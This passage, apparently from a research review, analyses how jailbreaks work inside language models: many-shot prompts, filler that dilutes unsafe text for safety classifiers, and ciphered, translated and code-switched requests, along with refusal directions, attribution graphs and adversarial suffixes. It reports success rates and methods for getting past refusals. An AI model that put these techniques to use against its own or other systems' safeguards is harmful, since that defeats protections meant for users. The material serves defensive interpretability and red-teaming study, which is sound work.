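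Kim and colleagues also kept the length fixed and changed the content. They compared harmful demonstrations with harmless questions and answers, an equal mixture of the two, one demonstration repeated throughout, ordinary essays and meaningless placeholder text. In the Llama models, harmless demonstrations worked as well as harmful ones or better. They conclude from this that harmfulness matters little and that the model picks up a general tendency to respond. The results for Qwen2.5 7B fit this conclusion less well, since the success rate with 512 shots was 86.6% for harmful demonstrations, 70.8% for harmless ones and 50.0% for the mixture.

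The adversarial instruction used in all these comparisons could jailbreak some models without any demonstrations. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, answered about 36% of the requests with no shots. The harmless demonstrations may therefore have only changed how well the instruction worked, and might not jailbreak a model by themselves. With a plain instruction, Kim and colleagues report results only for harmful demonstrations, which had almost no effect until the context was close to its maximum length. In Llama 3.1 70B, success rose from 4% at 256 shots to 78% at 512. The comparison lacks a condition that pairs the plain instruction with harmless demonstrations of the same length.

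Some of their additional results suggest that the content of the demonstrations matters. In Gemini 1.5 Pro, 512 varied harmful demonstrations succeeded 31.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for one harmful demonstration repeated 512 times and 3.0% for a repeated harmless one. Length alone can't explain that gap, but either variety or harmfulness could, because they did not test varied harmless demonstrations on Gemini. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, harmful demonstrations worked better than harmless ones, as one would expect if the model learns from them.

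Differences in the demonstrations may explain part of the disagreement between studies. With a plain instruction, Kim and colleagues found almost no successful attacks on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B at any length. Chen and colleagues reached 63.5% on the same model, and Ackerman and Panickssery found it highly vulnerable at 48 shots. Kim and colleagues took their demonstrations from public datasets and suggest this may be why their results on topic diversity differ from those of Anil and colleagues. If their demonstrations were weak evidence of compliance, swapping them for harmless text would make little difference.

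### Separating dilution from length

The clearest measurements of dilution come from safety classifiers, models that label a text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed an unsafe passage among neutral Wikipedia text and extended the total from 250 to 32,000 words. For comparison, they repeated an unsafe passage until it filled the same length. Both methods lengthen the text, but only the neutral filler dilutes the unsafe part.

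The share of unsafe texts that the classifiers caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with filler, but only from 85.4% to 67.5% with repetition. The researchers conclude that dilution causes most of the drop and that length alone has a smaller effect.

They also measured attention from the last token before the verdict in six of the classifiers. Filler made the text 128 times as long, but attention on the unsafe passage fell only to between a third and a fifth of its original level. This is a much smaller drop than an even spread of attention would predict, as in the example of the selective head. With repetition, attention on unsafe text was higher at 32,000 words than at 250.

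Two interventions suggest that this loss of attention matters. When the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage, the classifiers caught 70.2% of unsafe texts, up from 47.8%. When they left the same amount of random filler visible instead, the figure fell to 24.0%, so the improvement didn't come from having less text to read. The researchers also multiplied the attention on the unsafe passage by 8 in a small group of heads that respond strongly to such passages. This raised the share caught by 6.4 percentage points, a small gain compared with the loss from filler. The same change in random heads had almost no effect.

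Repetition isn't a pure test of length, because it also increases the amount of unsafe text:

$$\text{share of unsafe text} = \frac{\text{amount of unsafe text}}{\text{total length}}$$

Changing one of these quantities always changes at least one of the others. A classifier has far more evidence in 32,000 words of unsafe text than in 250, and this may offset some of the harm from length. The 18-point loss under repetition could therefore underestimate that harm.

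In many-shot prompts, the text around the request is harmful too. In *LongGuard*'s test of such prompts, the share caught fell from 93.3% to 39.4% as the prompts became 16 times as long. Neutral filler cannot explain this drop. The demonstrations often disrupted one classifier's output so badly that it gave no valid verdict, which is an effect of their content, not of dilution.

Classifiers also do a different task from chat models, so these results don't show that dilution causes many-shot jailbreaks. A researcher could test the dilution explanation by measuring attention from the post-instruction tokens to the final request at each shot count, once with harmful demonstrations and once with harmless ones of equal length. If attention fell equally in both cases but the model complied only after the harmful demonstrations, dilution could not be the whole explanation.

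### Comparing prompts with the same number of shots

Wessel combined the dose-response design with token-aligned pairs. Each harmless example is six tokens long and the final query is four, so a prompt with *n* examples has 6*n* + 4 tokens, plus a start token in some models. At each shot count, Wessel paired prompts of equal length whose examples follow different rules. Patching between the paired prompts measures how much each attention head contributes to distinguishing the rules.

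Repeating this with 1, 2, 4 and 10 examples shows how each head's contribution changes with the number of examples. In Gemma 2 2B, largely the same heads mattered at every count, and their contributions grew by up to eight times. The extra examples seem to strengthen a mechanism that is already active after one. Both prompts in a pair have the same length, so length can't cause the difference within a pair, but it could still affect how that difference grows as examples are added.

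Wessel's patches from ten-example prompts, described earlier, had two controls. The shuffled-token control kept the rule and the number of examples but changed the tokens. The other patched an equal number of random heads outside the circuit, at the same position as the heads that produce the answer. In Gemma, patching the relevant heads raised accuracy on one rule from 17% to 88%, while patching random heads lowered it to 9%. Replacing that many activations is therefore not enough to improve the answer.

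The patches raised accuracy from 1% to 56% even on prompts with no examples, while patching random heads gave 0.5%. This helps separate the effect of demonstrations from that of length, because the patched prompt contains only the query. Once the model has the relevant signal, it can follow the rule without a long context. But the activations came from a longer prompt, so the reference prompts need their own controls for length.

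A safety version would need demonstrations with a fixed format and two kinds of answer that take the same number of tokens. Here is a harmless example, assuming one token for each word and full stop:

| Part of the shot | Assistant answers | Assistant declines | Tokens in each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the capital of Peru? | What is the capital of Peru? | same |
| Reply | Lima is the capital of Peru. | I would rather not say that. | 7 |

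The two prompts each place *n* shots before the same final request. They have the same length and the same questions, and the final request is equally far from the system prompt in both. They differ in whether the assistant answers the questions in the shots. The researcher would first compare the answers to the final request, then patch activations from one prompt into the other, and repeat both steps at several shot counts.

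The two prompts alone would not give a neutral baseline, because a series of refusals can itself make the next refusal more likely. Further reference prompts with the same number and length of shots would help to identify what a successful patch carries into the direct request:

| Source of the patched activations | What it would suggest if the model now complies |
|---|---|
| Harmful questions on unrelated topics, answered | The signal does not depend on the topic |
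| Harmless questions, answered | The signal is a general readiness to answer |
| Harmful questions, declined | Length or format may be enough |
| Random heads from the original many-shot prompt | The patch may simply be disrupting refusal |

The third row serves the same purpose as a length-matched conversation in a study of Crescendo. It is the hardest to build because refusals are usually much shorter than helpful answers. Padding the refusals would again add filler, which can by itself change whether the model refuses. Shortening the helpful answers is probably better, but the researcher would have to check that the shortened demonstrations still jailbreak the model.

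## How are ciphered and translated prompts compared with the plain request?

Ciphered and translated prompts have few tokens that can be matched with those in the plain request, so researchers compare groups of prompts, usually at the post-instruction tokens. Even there, comparing a plain harmful request with its ciphered or translated version mixes the effect of the cipher or translation with any change in how the model responds to the harm. Adding harmless requests in both forms helps separate the two effects.

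### Four cells instead of two

The resulting design has four cells: harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and rewritten form. The usual measurement is the projection onto the refusal direction, which is how far an activation lies along that direction. Let *H* be the average projection of the harmful requests and *B* that of the harmless ones, with *p* for plain and *r* for rewritten. The difference of differences is

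$$\Delta = (H_r - B_r) - (H_p - B_p)$$

Here is an example with invented projections:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Rewritten | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Rewriting lowered the projection of the harmful requests by 3 but raised that of the harmless requests by 1, so the new form seems to push projections up. The gap between harmful and harmless requests fell from 6 to 2, a drop of 4. The two-prompt comparison, which uses only the harmful requests, would have shown a drop of only 3.

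Anything that adds the same amount to both kinds of request cancels out. That can include a new script, instructions that explain the cipher, or an equal increase in length. A difference in topic between the harmful and harmless requests also cancels, as long as it affects the plain and rewritten versions equally. Other changes don't cancel, as these invented cases show:

| Effect of the rewriting | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful minus harmless | Difference of differences |
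|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to every projection | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Weakens only the response to harm | 4 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Halves every projection | 4 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Makes the text unreadable | 3 | 3 | 0 | −6 |

If rewriting a prompt halves every projection, the harm projection drops by 3 even though the rewriting has no effect specific to harm. A researcher can check for this by measuring an unrelated contrast, such as cooking questions against travel questions, along its own direction. If that contrast also shrinks by half, the model probably represents everything more weakly in the rewritten text.

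Two further confounds remain. Translation inflates token counts unevenly, so it may lengthen the harmful requests more than the harmless ones. The refusal direction also normally comes from plain English prompts. If the model represented refusal along a different direction in ciphered or translated text, the projection would fall even if refusal were intact.

### Checking that the model understood

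The unreadable text produces the largest drop in the table. A model that can't read a request doesn't recognise its harm, so harmful and harmless requests look alike in the activations. The model may fail to refuse, but it can't give useful help either. A comprehension control tests whether the model understood the rewritten prompt. The researcher can use the rewritten harmless requests already in the four-cell design for this, by checking whether the model gives a relevant answer to each one.

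| Answer to the rewritten harmless request | Answer to the rewritten harmful request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Harmful and useful | The jailbreak worked |
| Relevant | Refusal | Refusal survived the rewriting |
| Relevant | Vague or off the subject | Unclear, since the model may be evading or may have misread this request |
| Irrelevant | Irrelevant | The model did not understand |
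| Irrelevant | Refusal | The model may be refusing the unusual form |

An early case shows how much this matters. Yong and colleagues had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and found that the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. They proposed a score that requires a useful answer as well as the absence of a refusal:

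$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A garbled answer that isn't a refusal might get 0.25 for being specific and 0 for being convincing, giving a score of 0.125. A method that only searches for refusal phrases would count the same answer as a full success. Across 1,361 responses rated by people, that method overestimated success by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.01 for the new score.

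A refusal and a failed decoding with no useful content both get a combined score of 0. They have different causes inside the model, so researchers studying mechanisms should report refusal and usefulness separately.

Souly and colleagues also tested in two ways whether jailbreaks reduce a model's abilities. They used the jailbreaks to rewrite harmful requests for Dolphin, a model fine-tuned to remove its safety training, and harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers. For activation studies, harmless questions are the more useful control because they test comprehension in the model under study. Dolphin might be able to read a cipher that this model cannot, or the reverse.

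### Comprehension varies with the model and the task

Stronger models lose much less ability under jailbreaks than weaker ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to multiple-choice biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. In transcripts from three models, decoding success correlated strongly with performance on the questions (0.793). Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, so a comprehension result for one model is weak evidence about another.

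The control should also be about as demanding as the underlying request. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. A model could therefore pass a simple recall test in a cipher but fail a harder task in it.

Guessing complicates multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that understands none of the questions still gets about 25% right. If its normal accuracy is 75%, its score falls by only two thirds.

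Zhu and colleagues asked each question in ten ways, including one that told the model to decode the text first, and reported the best result for each jailbreak. This suits their aim of estimating what a determined attacker could get. An activation study, however, should test comprehension with the same wording as the prompts it compares, because a model may understand a cipher when told to decode it first but not when asked to answer directly.

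*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* is a good model for measuring comprehension separately from refusal. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into fragments, scattered them through a long text and ended with a neutral question. They did the same with harmless requests to test whether models could put the fragments together. In the condition that required the most inference, with 64,000 tokens of text, the open model GPT-oss-20b reconstructed every harmless request, but only 40% of its answers to the harmful ones counted as safe.

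The main reason for the unsafe answers therefore can't be that the model failed to reconstruct the requests. Fu and colleagues caution that success on harmless requests doesn't directly show how the model processed each harmful one. The same caution applies to ciphers, since a harmful request might contain a rare technical word that is harder to decode than anything in its harmless partner.

Their scoring has the opposite bias from a search for refusal phrases. An answer counts as unsafe only if it fully carries out the harmful request, so an answer that misses the request counts as safe. When the whole request appeared in one place in the 64,000-token text, GPT-oss-20b answered only 75% of the harmless requests correctly, while 99% of its answers to harmful ones counted as safe. The model may have overlooked the request in some of those safe answers.

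### Matched requests in 18 languages

*Minionese* comes closest to a full four-cell design for languages. Ifebi and colleagues started with 385 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and had GPT-5.4 replace the harmful phrase in each with a parallel harmless one. Human reviewers checked that each pair had kept the same sentence structure and length. The researchers then rewrote both members of every pair in four ways, for 18 languages including English:

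- Standard translation puts the whole request into the other language.
- Code-switching translates only the phrase that differs between the harmful and harmless versions, leaving the rest in English.
- Transliteration translates the request and then changes its script, to a Cyrillic version for Romance languages and to Latin letters for the others.
- "Translationese" translates the request into the other language, back into English, and into the other language again.

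This makes 385 × 2 × 4 × 18 = 55,440 prompts. One of the harmless requests is "Write a letter encouraging peace and support toward a specific group or individual". The Japanese code-switched version changes only "encouraging peace and support toward", so of the four kinds of rewriting, code-switching comes closest to producing a token-aligned pair.

Ifebi and colleagues grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training data each has. English and French are in Tier 1, Korean and Arabic in Tier 2, Turkish and Swahili in Tier 3, and Yoruba and Guaraní in Tier 4. With standard translation, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. In Tier 4, the rate averaged close to 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 35% for Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use.

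The success of code-switching depended less on the tier. It succeeded on Llama 82% of the time in Yoruba and 46% in Guaraní. Translationese often worked better than standard translation in languages with a moderate amount of data. In Korean, for example, it raised the success rate on Aya from 14% to 51%.

Ifebi and colleagues also report how often each model stayed in a mainly refusing state:

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
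|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75% | 75% | 31% |

Ifebi and colleagues describe the change between Tiers 2 and 3 as a sharp transition. The percentages appear to be shares of the combinations of language and rewriting, since 31% is 5 of the 16 combinations in Tier 3. Sorting each combination into a refusing or complying state can make a gradual decline look sudden, and a few languages can change the percentage a lot. They also put 95% of Aya's Tier 4 results in the complying state, which is hard to reconcile with the 0% success rates for transliterated Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic on that model. Those two combinations alone would limit the share to 18 of 20, or 90%.

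### Does the match survive translation?

The reviewers checked the pairs in English, but the pairs can match less closely after translation. In the paper's French example, both English requests have 13 words but their translations have 19 and 17, so the translated pair differs in length as well as harm. The harmful request also changes meaning slightly, because the English version names two kinds of harm while the French repeats the word "violence" and loses the second.

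Such differences may average out over 385 pairs, but not if harmful phrases are consistently harder to translate. The researchers could count tokens again after translation with each model's tokeniser and have speakers of each language check a sample. Keeping only the pairs that still match would make the comparison cleaner, but those pairs might not be typical.

Code-switching has a different weakness. The Japanese words in the example keep English word order, which isn't normal Japanese. The harmless partner has the same flaw, so the flaw's general effect should cancel in the difference of differences. But the model could still misunderstand the Japanese phrase, which contains everything that distinguishes the two requests.

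The transliteration results raise a larger doubt. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use the Latin script, so transliterating them into it should change little beyond accents and similar marks. Yet on Qwen, the success rate fell from 75% to 0% in Yoruba and from 90% to 0% in Scottish Gaelic. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to transliteration depends on the script, but that can't explain a drop in languages that kept their script. A conversion error might explain it, and comparing the prompts before and after conversion would be a quick way to check.

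Ifebi and colleagues count an attack as successful if the WildGuard classifier doesn't label the answer a refusal. They first filter out incoherent answers, but the filter checks only language, characters and length, so a fluent answer on the wrong subject passes and counts as a success. The high success rates in Tier 4 could therefore include many answers to requests that the models didn't understand.

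Ifebi and colleagues generated answers to the harmless requests in every condition, so the data for a comprehension control already exist. A judge could score whether each answer addresses its request. If a model gives relevant answers to most harmless Yoruba requests, its failure to refuse the harmful ones is more likely to be a safety failure.

### The two proposed failure types

Ifebi and colleagues treat refusal as a threshold. The model refuses if

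$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top \mathbf{h} > \tau$$

where **h** is the activation at the last post-instruction token, **r̂** is the refusal direction found in English, and *τ* is the threshold. They propose that rewritten requests can get past this threshold in two ways.

In subthreshold activation, the model represents the harm, but too little of that signal lies along the refusal direction. For example, a harmful Turkish request with a hypothetical projection of 0.7 would fall below their threshold of 0.95 and not trigger a refusal, even if a probe could detect the harm. They consider this the main failure in Tier 3, where probes still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.85.

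In semantic recovery failure, the model's representation of the harm breaks down. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes performed close to chance in the later layers. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that transliteration can cause the same failure. They attribute the success of code-switching to a third process, in which mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language. They did not test this explanation by intervening on the model.

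A probe may succeed without detecting whether the model considers the request harmful. It learns from pairs that always differ in one phrase, so it may only be separating words for violence from words for peace. A more demanding test would train the probe on English activations and evaluate it on Turkish ones, because the probe could not learn the Turkish vocabulary in training.

The geometric evidence has a similar problem. Ifebi and colleagues compared the directions that represent harmfulness in English with those in other languages, and found angles of about 40 to 65 degrees for Tier 1 languages and 85 to 90 degrees for Tier 4. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles, so the Tier 4 result could mean that the model represents harm differently in those languages or that the probes found mostly noise. Comparing two probes trained on separate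 halves of the same language's data would show how much of the angle is noise.

Ifebi and colleagues classified most failures as "mixed", with both signals weakened, rather than as one of the two types. Across languages, the harm and refusal signals were strongly negatively correlated in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68) but positively correlated in Qwen (0.53). Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that these analyses are correlational, and they leave activation patching to future work.

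### One refusal direction in many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues translated English prompts into 13 other languages and extracted a refusal direction in each language by difference-in-means, with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then intervened on the models to test whether a direction from one language controlled refusals in the others, using 572 harmful requests per language.

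Removing the English direction made models answer many more harmful requests in every language tested. Removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, raising the share of harmful requests answered to around 90% or more in the languages where the models normally refuse. Adding a direction increased refusals. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B refused every harmful request in most languages. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel.

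Yoruba was the exception. Even without intervention, Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma lowered the rate in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%. As in *Minionese*, these rates don't show whether the model understood the requests, because a classifier only decided whether each answer was a refusal.

The universality claim also depends on which prompts the researchers used. Before extracting a direction for a language, Wang and colleagues removed the harmful prompts that the model showed no tendency to refuse in that language. This makes sense for finding a refusal direction, but it means the directions describe only requests that the model already had some tendency to refuse. The parallel directions suggest that models refuse in much the same way across languages, but they don't show what happens inside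 the model on requests that it answers.

### Weak separation or a missed threshold?

If the refusal direction is shared, something else must explain why translated requests get through. Wang and colleagues attribute it to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where *a* is the average distance to prompts in its own group and *b* the average distance to the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In Llama, the average was 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese.

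Wang and colleagues' figures show that weak separation alone doesn't explain the jailbreaks. Yoruba had a silhouette score of 0.32 in Llama, higher than German's, yet the model answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. They suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the groups are poorly separated. If so, the silhouette score is a poor way to compare languages.

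Changing the models' activations also changed whether they refused. The change was made along a direction that runs from the average activation for refused harmful requests to the average for answered ones. Adding this direction made the models answer 20% to 70% of the requests they had refused, and subtracting it made them refuse nearly all of those they had answered. But subtracting it might make the models refuse more of everything, so the test also needs harmless prompts in the same languages.

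Both studies conclude that the refusal mechanism is still there but gets too little input. They disagree about Tier 3 languages, where Ifebi and colleagues find that harmful and harmless requests remain easy to separate. Part of the disagreement could come from how the studies measure separation. If prompts within each group are typically 10 units apart because their topics vary, and the two groups are 3 units apart along one axis, then a prompt is typically about √(10² + 3²) = 10.4 units from prompts in the other group, and the silhouette score is only about 0.04. But a probe can still separate the groups perfectly if each varies little along that axis.

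Yoruba is also the only Tier 3 or Tier 4 language in *Minionese* that both studies tested. Wang and colleagues did not test the four Tier 3 languages, which are Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. For Yoruba, Ifebi and colleagues find almost no harm signal in the later layers, while Wang and colleagues find moderate separation at the layer where they extracted the refusal direction.

The choice of harmless prompts may explain some of this difference. Wang and colleagues took theirs from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, so their harmful and harmless groups differ in topic and style. A model that understands a little Yoruba could separate the groups by topic without recognising any harm. The requests in *Minionese* share most of their wording, so a model can't separate them this way.

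The two explanations predict different results once comprehension is controlled for. A researcher could keep only the requests whose harmless partners the model answers properly in Turkish, then compute the difference of differences on those. If the harmful requests still have a low projection but an English-trained probe classifies them as harmful, that supports subthreshold activation. If the probe misses them too, the problem is more likely in recognising the harm. Raising the projection to its English level would then test the threshold directly, provided the same change doesn't make the model refuse harmless Turkish requests.

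### Ciphers have much less evidence

Two studies have compared activations across languages (14 in one, 18 in the other), and one of them also intervened on several model families. The main evidence from model internals on ciphers comes from *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), which covers one kind of cipher in three models of up to about 8 billion parameters. The cipher was a random letter substitution that the model had to learn from examples in the prompt. The test on Qwen3-8B used politically sensitive questions, while the tests on Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B used harmful requests, with 120 pairs for each model.

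The cipher greatly reduced the score along a direction that separates sensitive from harmless prompts. The score fell by 66% in Qwen, 88% in Phi and 70% in Gemma. For Qwen, Frank also gives the average for plain harmless prompts, so three of the four cells are available:

| Qwen3-8B | Sensitive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 142.3 | 110.5 |
| Ciphered | 48.5 | not given |

If the cipher had only hidden the sensitive content, the score should have fallen to about 110. It fell another 62 points, about two thirds of the total drop, so much of the change probably comes from the cipher's form. The missing score for ciphered harmless prompts would show how much. If it were also about 48, the difference of differences would be about −32, the full size of the gap between the plain prompts. The model would then no longer distinguish sensitive prompts from harmless ones, either because the cipher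 hid the sensitive content or because the model couldn't read the text.

Frank also studied one attention head in each model, called a gate, that helps start a refusal, which later heads strengthen. Swapping the gate's activation between sensitive and harmless prompts normally changes the refusal signal. Under the cipher, replacing the gate's activation in a sensitive prompt had about 99% less effect in Phi and Gemma and 70% less in Qwen. These figures average the size of each change and ignore its sign, because positive and negative effects would otherwise cancel, so they don't show whether the gate's remaining influence pushed towards refusal.

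In Phi, copying the gate's activation from the plain request into the ciphered run raised refusals from 0 to 58 of 120, according to an automatic check that no person validated. This suggests that the later parts of the model can still produce a refusal if they get the right signal. Copying the activation from a plain harmless request would test whether the signal has to come from a harmful one. In Qwen, copying activations from the gate or from groups of up to ten heads produced no refusals, but the model had refused only 9 of the 120 plain questions, so there were few refusals to restore.

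In Phi, the sensitivity score rose above the harmless level again in layers after the gate, possibly because the model decodes the request too late for the gate to respond. But the models mostly treated the ciphered prompts as puzzles, and Frank leaves open whether the later signal reflects the meaning of the request or only the handling of a cipher. Tests of two other encodings in Qwen used just eight political prompts.

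Some models can't decode ciphered prompts, which makes further research of this kind difficult. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped ROT13, a simple letter substitution, because none of its models could decode it. It also dropped Llama 3.1 8B from the tests of Base64, a standard text encoding, because that model couldn't decode it. Only about a fifth of the two remaining Qwen models' answers to Base64 requests were at least moderately harmful, which leaves few successful jailbreaks to examine.

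Larger open models have also had difficulty writing in cipher. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that prompting could not get models such as Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 to reason legibly in ROT13, even on simple questions, so the researchers had to fine-tune a model to do it. Claude 3.5 Haiku managed it from a prompt, but its weights are not public, so outside researchers can't read its activations. Newer open models may do better. A researcher could also fine-tune a model to read a cipher, but would then have to repeat the plain half of the four-cell design on the fine-tuned model, because the training could change how it refuses.

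## Which tracing methods need no matched prompt?

Token counts have to match only when a researcher copies activations from one prompt into another. A researcher can instead trace the computation inside a single run, or score the model's components on many prompts without pairing any tokens. Both approaches can be used to study conversations, many-shot prompts and ciphers where ordinary patching isn't possible. But each effect still has to be measured against a baseline, such as a component set to zero or an average over other prompts, and the result can depend on which baseline the researcher chooses.

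### Attribution graphs follow one run

An attribution graph maps the tokens and internal features that led a model to one particular output token. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, builds this graph from a replacement model, in which a transcoder replaces the MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has many features, with only a few active at once, but it learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute. Because the reproduction is imperfect, the graph also contains error nodes for what the transcoder misses.

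Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, define the influence of feature *i* on feature *j* as

$$w_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial u_j}{\partial a_i}\, a_i$$

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of the first feature and *u*ⱼ is the input to the second. If the first feature has an activation of 3, and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of the second, the influence is 1.5. That is how much input the second feature would lose if the first were zero and the model responded linearly. A switched-off feature therefore takes the place of the second prompt.

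*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced Claude 3.5 Haiku on a prompt that concealed the name of a weapon and asked for instructions to make it. The model partly complied, although it refused the same request when asked directly. According to a follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the model began to refuse only when it detected a request to make the weapon, not when it detected the weapon alone. By then it had started to answer, and the pressure to finish a grammatical sentence kept it complying until the sentence ended.

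### Why one traced prompt is not enough

The follow-up examines a second prompt that disguised the same word differently and that the model refused. Anthropic chose it as a baseline for the successful jailbreak, expecting it to fall between the jailbreak and the direct request. But its graph contained no features specific to making the weapon, and the word "make" had little influence on the refusal.

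The researchers tested this. If "make" hardly mattered, the model should also refuse a harmless question about detecting the weapon in the same disguise. It did, and its refusal wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating one. When the harmless question used the disguise from the successful jailbreak, the model answered it. The disguise in the original refused prompt had made the model more likely to refuse, so that prompt was a poor baseline.

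The researchers also traced the word "creating" in the mistaken refusal. The graph linked it to features for the weapon's name and features for refusing, and they suppressed each group in turn:

- Without the weapon features, the features for "making" fell to 1% of their original activation, and the model declined to help with an unrelated topic.
- Without the refusal features, the features for "making" switched off completely, and the model correctly named the harmless topic that the user had raised.

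Both results fit the explanation that the model combined the concept of the weapon with a tendency to refuse and filled in a plausible verb. However, each intervention set the features to −10 times their normal value, which may put the model in a state it never reaches without intervention.

The graph did not show why the model refused in the first place, because tracing back from the features for harmful requests led mostly to error nodes. Anthropic speculates that the disguise resembled jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse in training, but found no direct evidence of this. Some feature labels were also misleading because the texts used to illustrate them were too narrow. For example, a feature that seemed to be about making the weapon also responded to usernames and computer code.

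A graph explains one output token on one prompt. Here, two disguises of the same word produced different outcomes for different reasons, so neither graph represents hidden-word jailbreaks in general. A general explanation would require tracing more words, disguises and models.

Wagle and colleagues tried to generalise by comparing graphs for 30 pairs of harmless and attack prompts in Llama 2 7B. They matched features by similarity instead of position, so the prompts could differ in length. Only four attacks succeeded. Changes in the most influential paths correlated with success (0.46), but removing the top three features stopped none of the four. The researchers suggest that the vulnerability is spread over many pathways, though they may also have removed the wrong features.

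The choice of pairs is a bigger problem. One pair compares a question about photosynthesis with an instruction to ignore safety training, so the graphs differ in topic as well as in the attack. Comparing each attack with its own refused request would remove much of the difference in topic.

### How much does each group of tokens contribute?

Token-group attribution divides a prompt into spans and measures how much each contributes to a later position. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, developed a version for adversarial suffixes. They measure what attention brings to the last template token before the answer. For a span *S* in one layer, the dominance score is

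$$D(S) = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{y}_i\right) \cdot \mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}$$

Here **y**ᵢ is the vector that the layer's attention heads bring from token *i*, and **y** is the sum of these vectors over all tokens. Suppose the request contributes (0, 2) and the suffix (4, 0), for a total of (4, 2). The scores are 4/20 = 0.2 for the request and 16/20 = 0.8 for the suffix. Scores for the whole prompt always add up to 1, so each span is compared with the rest of the same run.

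The score can miss a contribution that points in a different direction from the total. If the request contributed (−1, 2) and the suffix (5, 0), the total would still be (4, 2), but the request would score 0 and the suffix 1, even though the request changed the activation.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared optimised suffixes with five other kinds of suffix, including random text, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks, on 30 harmful requests. In the upper half of Gemma 2 2B's layers, the optimised suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the others. Across 350 optimised suffixes, dominance at layer 20 correlated moderately (0.55) with the share of harmful requests on which a suffix worked. The pattern held even among attacks that the model refused, so dominance doesn't only reflect whether an attack succeeded.

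In an experiment before the dominance measurements, blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens made nearly all of 1,000 successful jailbreaks fail. This shows that the connection matters, but blocking it also changes the attention on everything else. If the suffix has 0.8 of a head's attention and the request has 0.1, blocking the suffix raises the request's share to 0.5. The jailbreak might fail because the suffix's signal is gone or because the request gets five times as much attention.

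Another experiment helps with this problem. It shrank the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's message to the template tokens to a tenth of their size, without giving the lost attention to other tokens. The success rate in Gemma still fell from 60% to 9%, so many of these attacks can be stopped without extra attention on the request.

### What turns and shots would require

Ben-Tov and colleagues leave other kinds of attack to future work. A researcher could calculate their score for any span, but would have to settle several questions before using it on turns or shots.

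A span's total dominance depends partly on how much text it contains. If 64 shots each have a dominance of 0.01, together they have 0.64. The same number of harmless shots, with the same lengths, would show how much dominance a long block of examples normally has. For conversations, the researcher would need harmless turns of matching length in the same places, and separate scores for the user's messages and the model's replies.

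The score misses indirect influence because it counts only what a layer brings directly from each position. As with the masked replies in the Crescendo study, a later message may already carry information from earlier turns, so the first turn could be important even if its score is low. In the Chartres conversation, scoring contributions to "it" as well as to the final template token would show part of the path this information takes. Blocking all attention to the first turn would test its total influence but wouldn't show the path.

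The researcher must also decide which reply to explain. An adversarial suffix acts just before a single reply, but a conversation has template tokens before every reply. A multi-turn jailbreak could have its main effect at the second reply and only continue at the last one. Measuring dominance before each reply would test for this. It would still leave out the MLPs, because the dominance score covers only attention.

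### Comparing individual attention heads

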